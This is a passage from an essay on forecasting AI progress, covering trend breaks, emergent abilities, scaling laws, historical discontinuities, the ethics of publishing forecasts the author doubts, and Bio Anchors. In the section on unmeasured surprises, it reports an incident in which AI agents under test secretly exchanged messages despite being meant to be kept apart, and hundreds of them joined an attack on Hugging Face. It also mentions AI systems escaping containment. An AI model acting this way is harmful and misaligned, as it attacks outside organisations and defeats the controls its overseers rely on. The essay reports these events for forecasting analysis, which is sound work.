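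Steinhardt, who had commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, went further in his essay series *More Is Different for AI*. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) he gives four cases in which more of something led to a new kind of result. Cheap storage made it practical for programs to learn from data by about 1995, and faster computing made deep neural networks practical by about 2015. In 2020 GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. In 2021 researchers described "grokking", in which a network learns its training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but fails on nearly all new ones, then masters those too by the millionth step.

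Two of the four cases on Steinhardt's list came in the last two years it covers, and he concluded that trends will break more and more often. If he is right, extrapolating from past breaks gives a reason to trust extrapolation less. But four cases are few, and people remember recent ones best. Grokking, which researchers had seen on small artificial datasets, also seems a much smaller event than the rise of deep learning. Steinhardt admits that his list probably suffers from selection bias, and he offers to bet that more such changes will come, though he sets no terms. He doesn't want people to stop extrapolating. In a reply to a reader, he recommended giving data and philosophical argument about equal weight, though he leaned 70–30 towards data himself.

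### Whether the jumps are real

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They say nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. If so, a forecaster who watches small models can expect large ones to have surprising abilities without being able to say which.

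Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they blamed how researchers had scored the tests. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so their scores can jump even while the model's probability for each correct token improves smoothly.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every one right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 95% per step it completes 60% of tasks. Longer tasks exaggerate the effect:

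| Success at each step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model almost always fails a fifty-step task until it is very reliable at each step, so someone who tests only the whole task sees a sudden success. They could have predicted it by measuring how reliably the model completes the individual steps.

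The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic look somewhat less sudden. If we treat the answer to a three-digit addition as three equally hard, independent digits, a score of 1% means getting each digit right about 22% of the time, a score of 8% means about 43%, and a score of 80% means about 93%. Per-digit accuracy still rose a great deal between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but it had been rising at smaller sizes too.

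This objection is about whether people can predict a jump, and the jump can matter either way. An employer wants the whole job done and has little use for a system that gets 90% of fifty steps right. The change from 0.5% to 61% is real to her, even if a researcher could have predicted it. To predict the change, the researcher also needs to know which steps the job involves and how to score each one, which is hard for a task nobody has yet thought of giving to an AI.

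Some jumps persist in a different form even with smoother scoring, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute. Training starts from random numbers, and models that differ only in those numbers can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it, while the average over many models rises gradually. A forecaster could then predict what share of models will have the ability, but not whether a particular model will.

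### Predicting particular tasks

Since 2022, researchers have tried to predict "downstream" performance, meaning scores on particular tasks, from the loss or from smaller models. They usually hope that the score will follow a straight line once they apply a simple formula to the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study and found this pattern in only 18 (39%). On the others, depending on the task, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

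That doesn't mean 61% of abilities arrive as surprises, because a noisy score can be hard to predict even when no breakthrough has occurred. Some of the irregularity also came from how researchers ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which offered more answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, there seemed to be no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in the other, where the losses covered a wider range.

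Researchers usually measure the loss on text that the model didn't train on, and even their choice of text can change the result. Models trained on one collection of data seemed to learn a question-answering task sooner than models trained on another when the loss was measured on ordinary web pages, but later when it was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it. They allow that better methods may solve the problem. Their 39% figure also may not apply to the largest systems, because one of their two sets of models went no higher than a billion parameters.

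Other researchers report better results. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the text a model is given to the usual formula, and reports that the predictions hold for models outside the original sample whose training compute varies by a factor of a thousand. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network, trained on the past scores and losses of publicly available models, that predicts later scores. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on model families and tasks that weren't in its training data.

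An average error of two points is small, but it can hide a few large misses. If the network were wrong by one point on 64 tasks and by 34 points on the other two, its average error would still be two points. A company planning its next model would be happy with that record, but a forecaster who expects surprises would also need to see the largest errors to tell whether the method's record is consistent with her view.

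### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

The same contrast appears in the scores of the best AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026), it rose slightly faster, by about 16 points a year.

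The line has been very useful for forecasting. Drawn through the record scores of September 2024 (136.6) and June 2025 (147.5), it reaches 162.1 in June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Nobody could have drawn exactly this line in June 2025, because Epoch AI revises old scores as new results come in, but the revisions seem too small to spoil the forecast.

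Scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems, called Tier 4, changed very differently. The technology site QbitAI reports that the best score was about 5% when the problems launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the new model, or 97.6% in the company's more exact figures, which the software company Vellum reproduces.

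The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected set of problems after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have been less than 9% on the sound problems.

But steady progress can explain it. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so forecasters often work with its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no limits. A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.9, and 97.6% has log-odds of 3.7. If the log-odds had risen by the same amount every month, the score would have been about 48% after six months and 91% after eleven. In June 2026, eleven months after the launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score in OpenAI's table, 87.8%. One intermediate score is a weak check, but it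 gives no sign of anything unusual between July 2025 and September 2026.

A forecaster in July 2025 could still have been right about the index and badly wrong about Tier 4. If the log-odds had risen half as fast, the score in September 2026 would have been 59%. To predict 97.6%, she would have needed to know how strongly scores on these problems respond to general progress, which she couldn't have learned from the index. Even models released at about the same time with similar index scores can do very differently on Tier 4. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scores less than a point below it on the index, well within the margin of error, but it got only 73.2% on Tier 4.

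This comparison is good evidence that a combined score can rise steadily while scores on individual tests change abruptly, though it does little to show how often that happens. Tier 4 is an obvious example to choose because its score rose so fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, the best score at the end of 2025 was below what AI Digest's respondents had expected. A combination of many tests would also be expected to change more smoothly than a single test, because unusually good and bad results partly cancel out.

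Trends in totals can change too. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Someone who extended the earlier rate from that month would have predicted about 145 for June 2026 and been wrong by more than 17 points, over a year of progress at the new rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also accelerated in 2024, by 40%. That suggests a common cause, and the rise of reasoning models is the obvious candidate. A forecaster who extrapolates the index should therefore assign some probability to a change in its growth rate.

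### How often older technologies jumped

AI has too short a history to show how often its trends break, so some researchers have looked at other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends, including building heights and the strength of explosives. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, a jump to 800 today would be 100 years' progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

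*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities across 38 trends, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were equal to at least a hundred years. Many came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Only 14, in 12 of the trends, were both larger than a century and clearly outside the old trend, and ten events caused all 14. One of those events was the arrival of nuclear weapons. Grace says that explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and that the bombs of 1945 then increased this power thousands of times.

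These large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year. At that rate, a forecaster following 20 independent trends has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one in a given year. AI Impacts says its figures are at best a loose upper bound on the rate in similar trends, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps.

A forecaster can't use this figure as the chance that an AI trend will break, because the definition of a discontinuity is so demanding. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, so even a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points. That is more than twice the gap between a small language model that Meta released in February 2023 and the best model of June 2026. AI could double its rate of progress, as it nearly did in 2024, without producing anything that AI Impacts would count. In the group's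 own AI examples, neither the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor AlexNet, the program that made deep learning famous in 2012, made a ten-year jump.

The count also depends on which earlier trend the researchers assume. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. That put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

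Some jumps came from steady progress in something that people weren't measuring. In 1919 two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic, about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. As Grace notes, the record then reflected years of gradual gains all at once. Similarly, a model's improvement at each step of the fifty-step task hardly shows until the model can finish the whole task.

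Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities, read about each, and judged that 12 (24%) had shown a big one. He guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of those 12 as large and clear. He estimated that a typical technology has about a 0.1% chance of a discontinuity each year, much the same as AI Impacts' average. His sample is fairer, but the method relies on one person's quick judgement. In the discussion, someone from AI Impacts said the group had examined eight of the technologies on Sempere's list and found discontinuities in three, whereas Sempere had thought discontinuities plausible in seven of the eight.

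Another reader thought the exercise nearly useless for judging the risks of AI, partly because, as Alexander also argued, people can choose a smooth graph afterwards. Ships improved gradually in the countries that built them, but they could still have taken the Aztecs by surprise. Sempere answered that he hadn't searched for measures that would make progress look smooth. That is a fair defence of his count, but it doesn't answer the point about the Aztecs.

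### Surprises that no benchmark measures

People can forecast a measured quantity well and still miss what it leads to. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a blogger gives an example from the Covid pandemic. The blogger expected a bigger difference between countries with and without lockdowns because they didn't foresee that people would choose to stay at home once they heard about crowded hospitals. Forecasting the case numbers required forecasting how people would react to them.

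The blogger's examples from AI are similar. Early discussions of AI risk spent much time on whether a very capable system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. As far as the blogger knew, nobody had stressed that companies might connect increasingly capable systems to the internet for profit. In the comments, a reader pointed to a 2015 paper and a 2018 book chapter that had discussed those incentives. Another reader owned the book but had never noticed the chapter. So a possibility can already be in print and still be new to most of the people who need to plan for it.

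An incident in July 2026 shows why such surprises are hard to score. OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported the following month that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. A benchmark that measures how well an agent breaks into a computer when asked doesn't measure whether agents will organise themselves and attack a company outside the test.

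In public forecasts, AI Digest's respondents correctly thought it likely that in 2025 OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to act without supervision. But they were forecasting OpenAI's ratings, and someone could get both right without expecting an attack on a real company.

Whether anyone had forecast the incident depends on how closely the forecast has to match it. People had discussed for many years the possibility that an AI system would escape from where its makers meant to keep it, but it would be astonishing to find a forecast that mentioned hundreds of agents, secret messages and a company that hosts AI models. A forecaster can choose a question between these two levels of detail, such as whether any AI developer will report by the end of next year that its systems broke into an outside organisation during a test. She can put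 a probability on that without imagining the target or the method.

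## Reasons for and against publishing a forecast one does not believe

People often ask a forecaster for more than a single broad probability. They want to know which AI systems will arrive in which year, and how companies and governments will respond. A forecaster who expects surprises will also expect any detailed answer to be wrong somewhere.

A forecaster can expect surprises without knowing where they will arise and still believe what she writes, like the author in the preface paradox, as long as she says how likely she thinks each detail is. It is harder to say whether she may publish a probability, a date or a story that differs from her own view.

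A published forecast can differ from its author's view in four ways. She may publish her independent impression, which is the credence she would have from her own evidence and reasoning, rather than her all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people think. She may publish the output of a model that she only partly trusts. She may publish a scenario, such as *AI 2027*, without expecting events to follow it closely. Or she may choose a figure for its effect, such as announcing 30% when she believes 10% so that politicians will pay attention.

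### Three people with the same opinion

EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before taking others' opinions into account. According to EA Forum, Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

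For example, Ann, Bill and Carol want to know whether a company will release a robot next year. They all start at even odds. Each then finds a private piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the company will release the robot as if it won't. If the three pieces are independent, someone who had them all should multiply 2 by 2 by 2 and reach odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

They can publish what their own evidence supports, or they can publish in turn and update on whoever spoke before:

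| | Own evidence only | Updated on earlier speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Bill | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Carol | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Reader who multiplies | 8 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

Carol's 8 to 1 is what she should believe. But a reader who treats the updated opinions as independent arrives at 64 to 1, or 98.5%, by counting Ann's evidence three times and Bill's twice. The reader could avoid this by using only Carol's figure if they knew that Carol had listened to the other two, but readers of public forecasts rarely know who has listened to whom.

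Evidence can also go unreported. Suppose Carol's evidence is instead 2 to 1 against a release. After she hears Ann and Bill, her overall odds are still 2 to 1 in favour. If all three tell the public only whether they think a release is likely, they will all say yes, and nobody will learn that Carol found a reason to doubt it.

Multiplying the odds from independent impressions gives the right answer here only because everybody started at even odds. If they had all started at 1 to 4, each would publish 1 to 2, and a reader who multiplied the three would get 1 to 8. The correct odds are 2 to 1, so three people who each think a release unlikely can hold evidence that together makes it likely. If all three had started at even odds but read the same news article, the correct odds would be 2 to 1, however many of them reported it. A reader therefore needs to know each person's starting odds and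 evidence, as well as their published odds.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's 1% made him nervous and had probably shifted his second-order estimate, but that "it's first-order estimates we should be comparing here." If he had moved his published figure towards Christiano's, readers would have learned less about how differently the two men saw AI. Christiano separated the two kinds of estimate less strictly. He admitted that other people's higher estimates had probably helped to move him from 4% to 8%, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the past papers he had looked through. He also said that he was trying to ignore anything he knew about AI companies' plans, but that readers had no particular reason to trust him to do so.

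Scientists often publish something close to an independent impression. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, imagine a scientist whose careful study supports a new hypothesis, although earlier research, on balance, goes against it. She doesn't fully believe the hypothesis, but she publishes it and defends it in talks. Later studies prove it false. Dang and Bright think she behaved as she should. They suggest that a scientist's conclusion should be one she would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her latest study and the literature her field requires her to consult. If she adjusted every conclusion to fit all the earlier research, her colleagues might never hear about results that contradict that research.

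### Models and stories that their authors doubt

A model can be worth publishing even if its author thinks its answer is wrong, because readers can see how she reached it. As an invented example, suppose she calculates that automating a certain job will take 1,000 times as much computing as today's largest training run, and that the largest run quadruples every year. The model's answer is five years, but she expects eight because she suspects that companies will run short of suitable data.

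If she publishes only "eight years", a reader who disagrees has nothing to correct. If she publishes the model, a reader who expects training runs to double each year can work out that the answer should be ten, and somebody who knows about data can tell her whether the shortage is real. In his 2021 report on AI risk, for example, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, so a reader who thought one step half as likely could halve the result.

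Dang and Bright give the historical example of the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs of particles. In 1910 he told a colleague privately that this seemed the best model available for the time being, and that he had "no right to claim more". An experiment in 1912 ruled the model out for X-rays. By then his articles had prompted other physicists, including his main critic, Charles Barkla, to do much useful work. Bragg and Barkla both later won Nobel Prizes. This supports publishing doubtful models, though historians are less likely to remember those that led nowhere.

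Scenarios can help people rehearse decisions. In the early 1970s planners at Royal Dutch Shell, including Pierre Wack, gave managers several accounts of the future oil market instead of one forecast. In some, the producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. Another described how cheap oil could continue, which Wack later wrote would have taken three miracles at once. He wanted that story to show managers how much they had been taking for granted, not to convince them it would happen. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. By Wack's account, Shell's managers understood the change sooner than their competitors did. This is a single success described by one of the people responsible for it, so it is weak evidence that scenarios usually help.

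Someone who expects surprises has another reason to write a scenario: without a record of what she expected, she may later feel that she saw everything coming. If she writes a detailed account of 2030 now, she can check in 2030 which parts were wrong. To judge whether more parts were wrong than she should have expected, she also has to record how likely she thought each one was.

The main danger is that adding detail can make a story feel more likely even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The longer story can't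 be more probable, since it includes the suspension. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the longer story and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to imagine a break in relations.

A scenario about AI contains many such reasons, and some of its readers may have much less practice at judging probabilities. Its author can counteract this by publishing a second, conflicting scenario and by showing readers the product of the probabilities of the main steps.

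### Saying what one doesn't think

Moore's paradox, noticed by the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining", though both halves could be true. One common explanation is that a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it.

Philosophers disagree about what an assertion requires, and Dang and Bright describe several proposals. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Kent Bach thinks they need only believe what they assert. Jennifer Lackey thinks people may assert a claim if it is reasonable to believe and they assert it for that reason. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism gives her class a sound lesson on evolution.

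A forecaster would sound as odd as the speaker in Moore's paradox if she said, "There is a 40% chance that AI will replace most programmers by 2030, but I think the chance is 10%." She could sensibly say, "My model gives 40%, but I think the chance is 10%," because she believes that claim about her model. If she gives the 40% figure without mentioning her model or her own estimate, readers will assume it is her opinion, since a forecast normally expresses what the forecaster believes.

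Plakias (2019) argues in *Publishing without belief* that philosophers do nothing wrong by publishing work they don't believe, even if they keep their disbelief to themselves. In one of her examples, an author finds a good answer to an objection to nonnaturalism, a view about ethics. He publishes it under the title "A Defence of Nonnaturalism", although he finds the view implausible for other reasons. In another, a graduate student attacks a position that she suspects is right.

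Plakias worries that if people could publish only what they believe, those who doubt their conclusions whenever able colleagues disagree would publish less than those who never doubt themselves. She ends her abstract by asking whether she believes her own arguments, and answers that if they are right, it shouldn't matter.

Fleisher (2019), in *Endorsement and assertion*, distinguished claims that advocate a theory from claims that add to a field's stock of information. In a reply to Plakias the following year, he accepted publishing a claim without believing it when the claim is advocacy, but not when it is evidence. One of his examples is an author who writes an encyclopedia article, which readers take on trust, after reading only a few of the works it describes. Plakias objects that the rule is hard to apply because a student can take a sentence as evidence while an expert takes the same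 sentence as an invitation to argue.

Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, asks why an author might not believe a claim she publishes. If a neuroscientist had planted an inexplicable doubt in the author's brain overnight, readers would lose nothing by not hearing of it. But doubts usually have reasons, and Sarıhan thinks it is wrong to hide reasons that bear on the claim. For example, an author rebuts a popular objection to interrogation by torture and titles the article "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture", but leaves out better objections she knows of to improve her chances of publication.

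Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, suggests that researchers who don't believe a claim publish a weaker one that they do believe. A philosopher who has answered one objection to nonnaturalism can say so without saying that nonnaturalism is true. Buckwalter adds that Bragg often qualified his claims, which suggests that he felt bound by a similar rule. He also stresses that readers have to rely on a researcher's sincerity because they can't check everything she did. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares the pressure on academics to publish with the pressures that produce fake news.

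Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, replies that cautious claims attract less attention, and that some authors distrust themselves rather than their evidence. Her example is Rayna, a conscientious but insecure philosopher who publishes a correct argument and has little confidence in it. Telling Rayna to state her exact confidence doesn't help, because she doesn't trust herself to judge it. Plakias also says that a famous philosopher's belief in a claim is not good evidence for it. Journal reviewers assess papers well without seeing the author's name.

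Plakias limits her case to philosophy, and it is much weaker for forecasts. A reader can examine an argument about ethics for herself. But if a superforecaster publishes a probability of 10% without reasons, the reader can learn only that somebody with a good record believes it. If the superforecaster doesn't believe it, the reader wrongly thinks she has learned something. A forecast without reasons is therefore more like Fleisher's encyclopedia article than like an argument. Sarıhan's objection also applies to a modeller who knows that her model leaves out a shortage of data and doesn't mention it. Dang and Bright are otherwise permissive, but they don't extend that permission to statements aimed at policy-makers, for whom many AI forecasters write.

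### What scores and prizes encourage

A forecaster's scores give her a selfish reason to be honest. Suppose she believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she expects a Brier score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If she reports 90%, she expects

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Lower is better, so exaggerating costs her 0.04. In general, if her credence is p and she reports r, her expected score is

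p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Since the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, a small exaggeration is penalized very little. Reporting 75% instead of 70% worsens a forecaster's expected score by only 0.0025. It would take about 1,300 independent questions of this kind before the expected loss was twice its standard error. A forecaster who regularly adds five points to alarm people will probably not be caught.

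Proper scores also conflict with the advice to publish independent impressions. If Carol can see Ann's and Bill's forecasts before submitting her own, she will expect a better score from her all-things-considered 8 to 1 than from her independent 2 to 1. A tournament with a visible running forecast therefore encourages participants to submit the kind of all-things-considered forecasts that led the reader to 64 to 1. The organisers can fix this by asking for two forecasts, one before participants see anyone else's and one after, and scoring both.

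Most competitions, however, give a prize or a title to whoever scores best instead of paying everyone according to their score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show how this changes the incentives with an example of two people forecasting one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80% but worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225.

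Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyse forecasters who care about both their scores and beating a rival. These forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe. A well-calibrated forecaster can then look overconfident, although a reader who understands the incentive can correct for it. Contestants do behave strategically. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

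Such contests are a particular problem when everybody expects surprises. If 20 commentators each confidently predict that a different trend will break, and one of those trends does, the commentator who picked it will seem to have foreseen the break, even if none of the 20 knew where it would come.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner. Their remedy is a lottery. With two forecasters, each wins with probability

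½ × (1 + own score − rival's score)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error, so that higher is better. By the lights of the woman who believes 80%, an honest report now gives her a 50.5% chance of winning, and reporting 95% gives her 49.4%. The drawback is that the winner of one such lottery is nearly random. For many independent events, they propose a separate lottery for each and a prize for whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

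Exaggeration can help a reader who simply averages forecasts. Every forecast includes the information that all the forecasters share, so the average gives that information too much weight and each person's private information too little. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) studies a contest for the guess closest to an unknown quantity. The contestants exaggerate their private information, and the average of their guesses is more accurate than the average of honest guesses would have been. Similarly, Ann, Bill and Carol's independent impressions average 67%, well short of the correct 89%. If each exaggerated to 80%, the average would be closer. But 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so a reader who knew how to combine independent evidence would again get 64 to 1. Witkowski and colleagues point out that there are now better methods than simple averaging,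 which can take advantage of honest reports.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

These calculations assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the event, but a warning about AI may be meant to affect it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that hackers will break into a company's AI system next year if nobody warns the company. If a forecaster publishes a probability, the company takes precautions that lower the chance by half a percentage point for each point in the forecast.

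If she publishes 60%, people's reaction lowers the chance from 60% to 30%, so her forecast is wrong. If she publishes 40% instead, the chance falls only to 40%, which matches her forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that there is always some figure that remains correct after people react to it, as long as their reaction has no sudden jumps.

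If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no figure that would be accurate once published. For example, if a company ignores any risk forecast below 50% but fixes everything when the forecast is 50% or higher, the risk is 60% in the first case and 10% in the second, so every possible forecast is wrong. In other cases, more than one figure can be accurate. If investors follow a forecaster closely, a new kind of chip might have a 20% chance of success if she says 20% and an 80% chance if she says 80%, so she can't choose between the two figures on accuracy alone.

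Scoring rules can also favor a dishonest forecast here. In the example where the risk falls by half a percentage point for each point added to the published forecast, the honest forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Publishing 42.5% gives a slightly better score, 0.239, because the higher forecast lowers the risk and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

She can mostly avoid these problems with conditional forecasts, such as 60% if the company does nothing and 10% if it makes the repairs. The company can react however it likes without making either figure wrong. But only one condition will come about, so nobody will be able to score the other forecast.

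A forecaster who cares more about preventing the break-in than about accuracy may be tempted to publish 100%, since by the same rule that would cut the risk to 10%. This is the strongest argument for choosing a figure for its effect, but the tactic works only while the company believes her figures. Nine times out of ten no break-in will follow, and the company can't tell whether its precautions prevented one or she exaggerated. Once it suspects exaggeration, it will discount her honest warnings too, and perhaps those of other forecasters.

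### What a label can put right

A forecaster can easily label an independent impression by saying that she would give 40% on her own evidence but gives 20% after allowing for other people's views. Someone making a decision can use the 20%, and someone combining several people's evidence can start from the 40%. She can label a model's forecast in the same way, as long as she lists the important things she knows the model leaves out. She then satisfies Sarıhan's demand for reasons, and readers can still correct her assumptions.

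Scenarios are harder to qualify, because people remember a story better than the note attached to it. Sarıhan imagines a persuasive article against pandemic lockdowns whose last footnote reveals that the author doesn't believe its thesis. Few readers would get that far, and journalists who quoted the article would probably leave the footnote out. A scenario writer should therefore give her own probabilities in the opening lines and repeat them at the main turning points, so that anyone who quotes a passage is likely to include them.

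Labeling a figure as chosen for effect does not justify publishing it. If a forecaster publishes 30% to alarm people and notes that she believes the probability is 10%, readers who see the note will use 10% and the rest will be deceived. She would do better to publish 10% and argue that it is high enough to justify action.

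## AI forecasts that differed from their authors' own views

Several AI forecasters have attached such labels to their work, with mixed results. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model that depended on an input she had hardly studied. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's team published a scenario set earlier than its authors' median dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead named no date. We can compare the three by what readers came away believing, whether anyone could correct the mistakes, and what people could score afterwards.

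### Bio Anchors

Cotra wrote her report, known as Bio Anchors, for Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on AI risk. She wanted to estimate when developers could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Training GPT-3 in 2020 had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Cotra asked how many operations AGI would take, and how quickly the number available was growing.

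For the first question she used five comparisons, the "anchors" of the title, and took a weighted average. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another counted the computing done by all animal brains in the history of evolution. For the second question she combined trends in spending, in the price of computing and in algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations. The product is called effective compute. The waiting time is then

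years = log(operations needed / operations available) / log(yearly growth)

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude and the growth Cotra assumed at 3.6 times a year, which would close the gap in about 22 years. Cotra's full model spread probability over all the anchors and had a median of about 2052 (Alexander gives 2053).

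She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", the weakest part of her forecast, and that she expected many readers to want to change her assumptions. She still kept her median estimate.

Yudkowsky thought the method was unreliable whatever warnings came with it. His 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* discusses an earlier attempt by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec reasoned that supercomputers would by then perform 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need given what they know. A forecaster can extrapolate the first from a graph,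 but Yudkowsky thought ignorance of either of the other two was enough to ruin the prediction.

He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens guaranteed that the law was true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Yudkowsky also doubted that caveats would make readers cautious. He expected a huge, careful report with many alternative calculations to give more authority to an estimate that he thought Cotra should have thrown out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was a tool for making debates about AGI timelines more concrete. It had led him to expect AGI later, because some arguments for early dates now seemed weaker to him. He guessed that it had moved other people the opposite way, and he accepted that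 someone with a better method might reasonably ignore it.

Alexander's review found that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. Her main error was algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Effective compute has actually grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, and at that rate the gap closes in about 12 years instead of 22.

Cotra's main source was a study of how much computing researchers needed each year to match an image-recognition program from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress on narrow, well-defined tests would be faster than progress towards AGI. But even the study's rate would have cut the 22 years only to 18. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers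 have already made the obvious improvements.

The strange anchors mattered less than the growth rate, though critics had paid them more attention. With growth of 3.6 times a year, setting the requirement ten times too high delays the forecast date by less than two years. An error in the growth rate affects every year until that date.

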